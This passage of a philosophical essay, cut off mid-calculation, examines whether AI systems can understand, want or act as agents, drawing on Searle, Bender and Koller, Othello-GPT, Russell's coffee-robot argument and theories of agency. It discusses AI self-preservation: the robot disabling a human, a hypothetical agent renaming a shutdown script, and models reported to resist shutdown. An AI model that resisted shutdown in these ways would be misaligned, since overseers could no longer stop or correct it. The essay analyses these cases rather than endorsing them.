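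Hardware is harder to classify. Searle's argument concludes that a program *by itself* is not enough for understanding, but any running computer is also a physical object with physical powers. Searle nevertheless held that programmed computers understand nothing. This conclusion requires the further claim that electronics lack whatever in brains produces meaning. He argued that water pipes, or stones and toilet paper, could run the same program and are plainly the wrong material for understanding. This relies on intuition, and he didn't identify the property that neurons have and circuits lack. Someone could in principle investigate that property, but until somebody knows what to look for, Searle's empirical question is no easier to answer than if he had ruled machines out by definition.

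### The octopus and the crow

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument about language models that resembles Searle's but concerns how a system learns. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system that learns from form alone has no way to learn meaning. This doesn't exclude machines in general, because they allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data connected words with other things.

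In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable on the sea floor. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting replies that it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. Small talk goes well. Then the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. Later, chased by a bear and with only some sticks, the speaker asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail at this point, because it cannot connect the words "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

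In Bender and Koller's argument, unlike in the Chinese room, the missing meaning is supposed to affect performance. Their clearest prediction concerned arithmetic. They asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They argued, wrongly, that no model trained purely on form could do the task. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a small network was trained only on symbols for sums modulo 113, where numbers wrap round as on a clock with 113 hours. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on sums it had not seen.

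The bear example gives a less clear result. Present chatbots offer sensible advice about bears and sticks, but they have read a great deal about both, and most have also learned from human ratings or images, so a defender of the argument can say that they differ from the octopus. Nobody can test the catapult example on a text-only system, because such a system has nothing to build with. The premise that form alone carries no meaning is not a prediction, because even if a form-only system answered perfectly, one could still say that the human reader supplied the meaning. Bender and Koller said this about the octopus's small talk.

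Beckmann and Queloz retell a parable by Kenneth Li in which a crow sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their moves in the board game Othello. The crow never sees the board, yet it starts calling out legal moves. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the game. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

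Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT only on written lists of Othello moves. It predicted legal moves even in a quarter of the game tree that they had kept out of its training. They then trained a probe, a second small network, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe's error rate fell as low as 1.7%. A probe can find patterns that the model itself doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the internal record of a disc. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it does use an internal record of the board to predict moves.

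This is strong evidence against the idea that a system trained on form can learn only surface patterns, but weaker evidence about reference. The same internal grid would fit any game with Othello's structure, and nothing in the lists of moves would identify which game was being played. Bender and Koller could say that the model has learned the structure of the game but not what "disc" means. Othello is also a small world, with 64 squares and no hidden information, and towards the end of a game the model seems to rely less on its internal board and more on shortcuts.

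### Tests that a machine could pass

Some researchers define understanding so that a machine might have it or lack it, and then test which is the case. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts with exams designed for people. An exam can test a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

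"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f\** as the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f\** on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding, named after Potemkin's sham villages, if it agrees with *f\** on the keystone but not everywhere else. Turing's oral examination on a sonnet also assumes that examinees misunderstand only in the ways people do. If machines can misunderstand in other ways, a good performance shows less about the machine than it would about a student.

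Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models that had passed to use the concept:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
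| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate looks worse than it is because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. In a separate test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged their own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini under 2%.

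These failures matter in practice, because a model that defines "informed consent" flawlessly when a hospital tests it could still misclassify consent forms. But the comparison with people needs more support. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and did not report giving people the same tasks. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are no guide to current ones. The finding excludes those models based on evidence of how they performed, so a model that both defined and used concepts correctly would pass.

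Beckmann and Queloz look inside the models instead. They define understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. A model at the lowest level connects different descriptions of one thing. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model's output described the model itself as the bridge. A model at the next level connects facts about the world and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. A model at the highest level finds a principle that unifies many facts, as the network that learned sums modulo 113 did.

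That network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums shot up. Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was doing. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

To add *a* and *b*, it in effect gives every candidate answer *c* a score that is the sum, over several frequencies *k*, of

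cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term is largest when *c* is the right answer. For 55 + 71, the angles add up to 126 steps, which is once round the circle and 13 more, so the answer is 13. With *k* = 1 alone, 12 and 14 would score about 99.8% as much as 13. Higher frequencies separate 13 from its neighbours but also give high scores to some wrong answers elsewhere. Only the right answer scores well on all of about five frequencies, so adding them together makes it stand out. The researchers checked this by disabling parts of the network. They could also watch the general method form while the memorised answers were still there.

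Searle would say that this is all syntax, and by his definition it is. He and Beckmann and Queloz could still agree about everything in the network. Much of the dispute goes away if we follow Chalmers and use two words, one for grasping what symbols are about and one for having an internal method that captures the rule and extends to new cases. The remaining question is whether having enough of these methods would ever amount to grasping what symbols are about.

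The internal evidence also helps explain the potemkins. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models use general methods and crude shortcuts side by side, so one model can have a real method for addition and only a shallow one for rhyme. Finding a good mechanism for one task is therefore weak evidence that the model has one for another.

### Proof without understanding

The man in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. Searle built that into the story, and he wrote that a system could have human capacities in some field with no intentionality at all. His example was his adding machine. So his argument gives no reason to expect a program to fail at any task that consists of producing the right symbols. (In 2014, reviewing Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, he argued that such machines would have no motives, which is a separate claim.)

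A much harder case than the adding machine came in 2024, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Only five of the contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean's checker is very like the man in the room, because it accepts any step the rules allow without needing to know what a number is. The proofs are valid whether or not AlphaProof knew what a number is. This is compatible with Searle's view, but anyone who had used that view to predict that programs could never solve such problems would have been wrong.

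People can make the same mistake about danger. A model doesn't need to understand what a bank is, in Searle's sense, to break into a bank's computers, because breaking in requires only sending the right symbols. Someone who says the model couldn't break in because it doesn't understand banks might instead mean that it would misapply what it can recite. They may be right, and they can test this by giving the model a copy of the bank's network to attack.

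## Wanting: the argument that without consciousness there is no motive and no danger

Someone can accept that a program could break into a bank without understanding banks, and still feel safe because no program would ever want to. John Searle held a view like this. In October 2014, in The New York Review of Books, he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more capable than people might destroy us. Searle replied that computers will not do this "all by themselves", because they have no motives. His argument goes roughly like this:

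1. What a computer does counts as computing only because conscious people can interpret it that way.
2. So running a program cannot make a machine conscious.
3. A motive is real only in something conscious.
4. So a programmed computer has no real motives.
5. A computer would set out to destroy us on its own only if it had a real motive.
6. So no computer will set out to destroy us on its own.

Searle had long held that users supply the meaning of a computer's "4". In the first step he held that they also supply the addition, because a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that somebody can read as addition. Preston explains that this is supposed to rule out a mind because whether a state means something is a fact about the state itself, while computation depends on an observer, so computation can't give the state its meaning. This goes further than the Chinese room argument,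 in which Searle granted that computers really do run programs.

Even if the first step is true, it hardly matters to a question about danger. The number on the calculator's display depends on which keys someone pressed, whether or not anyone reads it. If the calculator is connected to a pump, a wrong sum can flood the cellar without anyone interpreting it. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) makes the related objection that if a machine built from circuits were arguing the point with us, what we called its processing would make little difference.

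The third step is the definition, which together with the first two means that nothing a programmed computer did could reveal a motive. But Searle allowed for an artificial brain that duplicated the causal powers of a real one, much as an artificial heart really pumps blood. Such a brain could have motives, presumably including bad ones, so his reassurance covers only programmed computers. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that AI is or could be conscious, but he too allows that someone might build a conscious artefact if it were closer to a living system than a digital computer is.

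Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, gives a sympathetic and more intuitive version of the argument. Nervous systems process information, which machines now often do better, and they also produce awareness and feelings such as desire, which machines don't do at all. More processing doesn't seem to produce feelings, since a mouse can feel fear and a laptop can't. Levine concludes that computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us, and that they won't object if we change their instructions to keep ourselves in charge.

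"No objection" could mean that a computer feels no resentment when someone changes its instructions, or that it will leave the change in place. Levine may well be right about the first, but the second depends on what the computer's program does. We trust tables, which also have no feelings, mainly because they don't select actions based on what those actions will lead to.

### Planes, chess and malice

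Searle himself asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and Hibbard (2014) quotes his answer in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*. Searle said that for many purposes it is enough, so if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But if we are worried about a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, it matters whether the malice is real, and Searle argued that it can't be real without consciousness.

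This is a fair point about malice. But if a machine can fly a plane without being conscious, it can also fly one into a mountain. Searle conceded that he could easily imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human they recognised. By his account those robots would have no motives, but they would be just as deadly. The remaining dispute is about the phrase "on its own", and whether a computer could come to do something terrible when nobody had meant it to.

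Programs often do things that nobody intended. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The example comes from *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The reply also responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would remain a tool because it would be centuries before anyone could make it "intentionally evil to us."

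MIRI rejects the fifth step. In the scenario that most interests Bostrom, a machine becomes extremely good at planning and testing theories, and keeps taking whatever actions its planning ranks highest. It may then treat people as resources or competition. MIRI thinks a powerful planner could drive others to extinction without hating them, as an invasive species can. Bostrom also disagreed with Searle in a footnote, saying that a machine could have true intentionality, but he called the matter irrelevant to his book. MIRI points out that Searle never mentions this.

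In his review, Searle also denied that the computer Deep Blue literally played chess when it beat Garry Kasparov, because, he argued, a player has to be conscious of playing. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush us. We would care more about which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, than about whether it met the definition of a chess player.

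Hibbard rejects the same step and says that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. One danger Hibbard lists is a computer that works for people's approval and, without needing any malice, gets more of it by modifying the people.

The fifth step has a better defence than the one Searle gave. MIRI admits that we can't rule out that a machine would need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do. If so, unconscious computers might be safe because they would be incompetent. But every new skill a machine acquires is a problem for this defence. Either AlphaProof found its Olympiad proofs without consciousness, so that kind of problem-solving doesn't require it, or AlphaProof is conscious and Searle was wrong about programs. Searle had also already granted that unconscious machines could drive and win at chess.

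### "Because it's not alive"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reached Searle's conclusion with a shorter argument. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", which means treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, Andreessen says AI doesn't want anything and has no goals "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

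Some philosophers have careful reasons for tying agency to life, but Andreessen mostly assumes the connection. He also demands that people who warn about AI say what would falsify their hypothesis. The demand is reasonable, but his own claim doesn't meet it, because if only living things can have goals, no behaviour by a computer could show that it had one.

In the same essay, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy, calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen gives the machine human virtues when he praises it but treats it as only code when someone fears it. Andreessen could answer that he wrote of "the machine version of infinite love", meaning that the tutor will act as a loving person would. But if something lifeless can have the machine version of love, it can also have the machine version of wanting,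 and the case for worrying about AI requires only that.

Andreessen's essay also argues that evolution never primed AI to compete for survival. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made this argument in 2019 in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own ancestors. In their view, intelligence no more produces that drive than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct. *The Selfish Machine* points out the odd consequence that intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten us, but our own inventions would not.

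Zador and LeCun say that artificial intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, so they do not deny that machines can have goals. They deny that a drive to survive will arise unless we build it in. This is a claim about causes, and evidence could refute it. Researchers could give capable systems ordinary tasks, with no instruction to survive, and see whether the systems interfere with attempts to shut them down.

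Language models make the test harder to interpret because they did not evolve but learned from the writing of humans, who did. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) retells the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut disconnects the ship's computer and it says that it is afraid. A language model trained on film scripts could produce that line by imitation, and perhaps resist shutdown for the same reason. Its resistance would then show that a machine can behave this way without having evolved, but not that every capable machine would.

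According to the summary in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry argues that properly designed systems have conditional, externally controlled goals, so they need not develop a drive to survive. This depends heavily on the systems being properly designed, and people who worry about shutdown have in mind systems whose designers got something wrong.

### The coffee robot

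The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a machine can act to protect itself without any survival instinct. His argument is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Russell and LeCun debated it publicly in 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

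Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with fixed probabilities and an agent picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The robot in his example is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell observed that the best solution is to press the button, even though the robot has no hatred or love of power.

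Suppose the errand takes *n* steps, the human switches the robot off with probability *p* at each step, and fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it presses the button to disable the human, and pressing is instant and carries no penalty, its reward is 1. So pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. With *p* at 0.01 and ten steps, disabling the human raises the robot's expected reward by about 0.096.

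Zador objected that attacking humans is risky, because they retaliate. LeCun objected that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, any more than they would build a car without brakes. We can put either objection into the model as a cost *c* for pressing the button. The robot then presses only if

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ > c.

With the penalty *c* at 0.1, the robot leaves the human alone on the ten-step errand. On a twenty-step errand, the gain from pressing the button rises to about 0.18, so the robot presses it. A penalty of 1 or more would stop it however long the errand, because the coffee is never worth more than 1. So LeCun is right that a simple term in the objective can remove this behaviour. But somebody had to know about the button and set the penalty high enough. If a second button locks the human out of the kitchen and nobody thought to penalise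 pressing it, the robot will press that one instead. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the debate, said that there are too many such caveats to add them one by one. MIRI quotes Russell making the more general point that when an objective mentions only some of the things that can vary, a system that optimises it will often push the rest to extremes, including things we care about.

As a real example of people correcting an objective, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved the opposite case, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. They can both be right, because people do choose bad objectives and do fix them. But they can fix them only if the system can't prevent the repair, and in the coffee model it can.

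Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the quarrel was about whether people can handle objectives that don't match human values. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell did not. They would still disagree under Chalmers's test of banning the disputed word. Russell did say that the robot had a "desire" to fetch the coffee, but he could have made the same point with "reward".

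### Where a real motive matters

Searle's definition still has uses. If malice means hating someone, an unconscious machine can't be malicious, and resenting it is a mistake. Much the same is true of blaming it and expecting remorse. It makes sense to be angry with the managers of Knight Capital, but not to expect the company's trading code to be sorry.

Whether a machine is conscious matters most for deciding what we owe it. MIRI says that if we learned an AI was conscious, the only obvious difference would be that we would have to care about its happiness. We can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, but we would want to know before deciding how to treat it.

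Even here, not everyone will accept Searle's definition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and a routine for planning. On a dispositional account, an agent has beliefs and desires if it is disposed to act on the beliefs to satisfy the desires, and the best candidates for a language agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory. Some theories of wellbeing hold that a person's life goes better when their desires are satisfied. If both are right, an agent that felt nothing might still have interests. Someone who finds that absurd has a good reason to require consciousness for either desire or wellbeing, but that reason has no bearing on whether the agent is dangerous.

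### Other words for wanting

Searle allowed that we design computers to behave "as if" they had a psychology. Dennett thought that having beliefs required nothing more. In a passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, he wrote that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that an interpretationist can credit a language model with beliefs and desires without saying that it is conscious, which directly denies Searle's third step. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. It treats our everyday habit of ascribing mental states as some evidence for undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, though further argument could overturn that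 evidence. It recommends much more caution about consciousness.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Their test is stricter than Dennett's, since a system could behave predictably without having the right internal representations, but a machine could still pass it.

David Chalmers offers a way to postpone the argument. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that desires it. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief and desire themselves in exactly this way, whereas Chalmers is stipulating the meaning of new words. Congdon gives the example of Anthropic's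 model Claude, which seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare and seems to have had a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

A writer who uses the prefix "quasi" to set aside whether a machine really wants something can end up assuming that it doesn't. Chalmers's definition does not imply this, and it would need an argument. The prefix can also suggest that a machine's desires are like ours but fainter, when they may be close to ours in one setting and bizarre in another.

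Evidence can partly settle whether any of these descriptions fits. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that describing early language models as having beliefs was not necessarily useful, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for such descriptions to predict them well. It also warns against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do.

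### An agent that won't stop

Suppose an agent has the job of translating 1,000 documents. Halfway through, it reads a note saying that a script will shut it down in five minutes. It renames the script so that it won't run, and goes on translating.

Searle would say that the agent wants nothing and that we should look at who wrote the program. Dennett would say that it wants to finish the job and believes the script would prevent this. Chalmers would say that it quasi-wants the first and quasi-believes the second. Goldstein and Levinstein's approach would be to look inside the model for a representation of the coming shutdown. If researchers could alter that representation, as others altered the discs on Othello-GPT's internal board, we would expect the agent to leave the script alone.

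Dennett's and Chalmers's descriptions give the same predictions, because Chalmers borrowed the test and changed only the name. If the agent wants, or quasi-wants, to finish, it should disable a second shutdown script when it finds one and ignore a script it takes to be a harmless backup. The claim that it has no motives predicts neither. Searle could get both predictions by saying that the agent behaves as if it wanted to finish, but then the predictions come entirely from the as-if desire. But Chalmers also ties the quasi-agent to a thread of conversation with its own memory, so a fresh conversation with the same model, and no documents to translate, need not contain the same quasi-desire.

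The predictions come apart when people disagree about *what* the agent is after, whichever vocabulary they use:

| What the agent acts as if it wants | Shutdown comes after the last document | Another copy will finish the job | Same shutdown, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get the documents translated | Allows it | Allows it | Still resists |
| To stay in operation | Resists | Resists | Still resists |
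| To play the part that the prompt suggests | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | May comply |

LeCun's answer to Russell belongs in the first row, because he said that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off. A participant in a comment exchange on the Human Progress newsletter argues for the third row, on the grounds that the same models that resist shutdown in one set-up comply in another, depending on the wording, which looks more like role-play than a lasting drive. Another participant agrees that today's models have no stable drive to preserve themselves, but says they don't need one.

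Each row calls for a different precaution. An agent whose only goal is to get the translations done will probably let someone stop it if another copy takes over the work. Providing a replacement won't help with an agent that acts to stay in operation. If the agent is playing a role, a test in which it shuts down politely gives the operator little evidence of how it will respond when the request is worded differently.

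## Agency: definitions that require a living body

Some philosophers and biologists hold that only a system that keeps itself in existence can act. An AI agent that renames a shutdown script seems to have done something, whatever it wanted, but on their view the renaming was just an event inside a computer, much as a landslide is an event on a hillside. Their detailed theory of what separates actions from other events implies that a bacterium acts but a chatbot doesn't.

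### What a bacterium has

Researchers in robotics and AI often defined agents with words such as "goal" and "action", which need defining as much as "agent" does. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) found that these definitions shared the idea of a system doing something by itself according to goals or norms. They drew three conditions for agency from this idea.

The individuality condition requires a system to set its own boundary with its surroundings. A cell does this by building its own membrane, whereas a desk, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because somebody uses them together. The argument for the condition is that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This shows that at least one system must draw its own boundary, but other agents could still rely on an observer to draw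 theirs.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues don't measure this by energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. (The cyberneticians of 1943 had classed a soaring bird as passive.) They write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of its surroundings and *Q* for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

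dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

The equations for *S* and *E* treat both sides alike. The asymmetry comes from the last line, in which the system changes one of the conditions, *p*, during a period *T*. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling freely.

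Normativity requires the system to act according to its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet. A tremor from Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own body, but it fails this condition because it doesn't aim at anything. A kitten has a norm, since it has to stay warm, but when its mother pulls it closer, the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards sugar satisfies all three conditions.

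In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its exchange with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

The model for this is autopoiesis, or self-production, a term the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a cell makes itself. Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes this process as circular. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working parts only because the cell keeps its interior in the right state. It can do so only because some of those parts form a membrane that controls what goes in and out.

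Unlike a rock, a cell lasts only if it keeps working, and it can fail. Defenders of this view say this is why sugar is good and poison bad *for the cell*, whatever anyone else thinks. By contrast, Jaeger points out that people can store, erase and reload a program without affecting how well it runs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, whose survival doesn't depend on saying the right words. If nothing that happens to a system can be good or bad for it, its successes and failures belong to the people who use it. The theory thus explains why a torpedo that misses has failed the navy rather than itself, a question that feedback accounts of purpose leave open.

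That is a serious argument, and it doesn't rely on consciousness. But it works best for explaining how staying alive can be a norm, and people have many other norms, some of which they die for. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because habits or patterns of brain activity might also form networks that sustain themselves. A smoker's habit, for example, sustains itself by producing more smoking, while harming the body. If a self-sustaining habit is enough for agency, nobody can exclude software without looking at how it is organised. Even biology has no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises, according to a review from the John Templeton Foundation (2023).

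### Mimicry and the talking library

Jaeger applies the theory to AI more strictly, arguing that organisms make themselves and so set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its goals from outside. In a cell, the genetic code and the machinery that reads it produce each other, while computer designers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Organisms also live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and information is scarce or misleading. An algorithm's world is small because its code and data already make everything in it explicit. Jaeger concludes that AI only mimics agency and would like people to stop saying "AI agent".

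Many people who deny that AI has agency accept the claim about goals. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack agency because they work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. But nobody programs a language model's objectives line by line, and experiments can partly answer whether training can give a model an aim of its own.

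The small-world claim looks more like a prediction. Jaeger says algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity, and that a purely syntactic system contains no double meanings. Yet *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which also denies that language models are agents, reports that they can explain jokes. Jaeger could say that explaining a joke is mimicry too. But if every success counts as mimicry, the claim doesn't predict anything a user would notice.

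Barandiaran and Almendros tested language models against the three conditions. ChatGPT fails on individuality because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. It fails on normativity because its developers supply the error measure used in training, and because nothing it does puts it at risk. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. A bare model only reacts to prompts, but it also takes its own output as input, and software that lets it plan and use tools gives it more control over what happens next.

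They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks", rather than an agent. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from. In their terminology, machines carry out "operations", agents perform "actions", and a "task" can be either. A model can therefore complete the task of booking a flight without performing an action.

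As evidence that models lack norms, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it. But they also describe "reasoning" models with self-evaluation built in. Even a model that caught all its own mistakes would fail their test, because the test requires self-maintenance and catching mistakes would do nothing to keep the model in existence.

They don't find this reassuring. They warn that people who call language models mere statistical processors tend to blame most of the risks on other people's hype, and so overlook what the models can do. In one of their examples, a system gets 98% of the steps in baking a cake right, but the cake still goes wrong. If each of a task's fifty steps has a 98% chance of success, the chance of getting them all right is about 36%. When nobody is supervising the system, errors build up whether the steps are actions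 or operations.

### Landgrebe and Smith on intelligence and will

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, claim that no computer will ever be as intelligent as even a crow, or have a will of any kind. (Harris is a neuroscientist by training who warns about superintelligent machines.) Their case depends partly on a definition and partly on mathematics.

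The German philosopher Max Scheler defined intelligence as an organism's ability, given by its physical makeup, to adapt to new situations. This ability appears suddenly, in actions that are new to the organism, serve its goals, and don't come from training or trial and error. The word "organism" excludes machines by definition. If we remove it, as Thomsen removed "human" from Hart's definition of punishment, a tester could check most of what remains by giving a machine an unfamiliar kind of problem. The ban on training is harder to apply. If it covers all earlier learning, it also excludes a mathematician's new proof, but a machine could pass if the ban covers only practice at the action being tested.

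The mathematical part does most of the work. Landgrebe and Smith say that every living thing is a complex system with seven properties:

- new kinds of parts and behaviour keep appearing in it;
- its parts interact in irregular ways that nobody can repeat exactly;
- several forces act on it at once;
- it is non-ergodic, which means roughly that one can't predict it from how much time it should spend in each of its possible states;
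- a flow of energy keeps it away from equilibrium;
- its behaviour depends on its context;
- it is chaotic, so nobody can measure its starting state precisely enough to predict it.

They argue that mathematics can capture only the regularly repeating patterns of such a system, like sleeping and waking. Since every AI program is a piece of mathematics, they conclude that no program can have intelligence.

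Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that nobody will ever predict a particular brain's next thought from measurements of its neurons, but making something with an ability is different from predicting a particular thing that has it. Weather is one of their examples of irregularity. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, yet their equations produce realistic storms. Landgrebe and Smith also grant that machine translation works by approximating some of what human speakers produce, without modelling the whole language system. They would need to show that intelligence can't be approximated closely enough in the same way. Scheler's definition doesn't include the seven properties.

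Their argument about the will doesn't use a definition. They say that an AI system will never develop a will because we can't model the will mathematically, and that one can't evolve in a machine because we can't recreate the conditions in which humans evolved. Both reasons assume that a machine could get a will only by copying ours, which is a claim about causes and could turn out to be wrong.

### Definitions that don't mention a body

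An older tradition starts with people rather than cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory in which an agent's mental states cause its intentional actions. In Donald Davidson's classic 1963 version, someone acts for a reason when a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the act would serve it together make sense of the act and cause it. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He performs one action, which is intentional when described as turning on the light but not when described as alerting the prowler.

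Davidson's account doesn't mention metabolism, but he held that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes bacteria and cats. Pacherie (2026) says in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes simpler kinds of agency hard to explain.

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders made agency relative to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer keeps track of. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is:

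- interactive, so that it and its surroundings affect each other;
- autonomous, so that it can change its state without something outside directly causing the change;
- adaptable, so that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A program that learns noughts and crosses counts as adaptable to someone who sees only its games, but not to someone who reads the code and sees one unchanging rule for learning. Floridi later described language models as agents without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros find this too generous, because not every output is an action, just as being blown towards a bicycle isn't reaching for it. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects to "without intelligence" and wants a narrower sense of "agent", in which things can be up to the agent.

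Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, wanted a definition that would help to find dangerous systems. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

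pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70,

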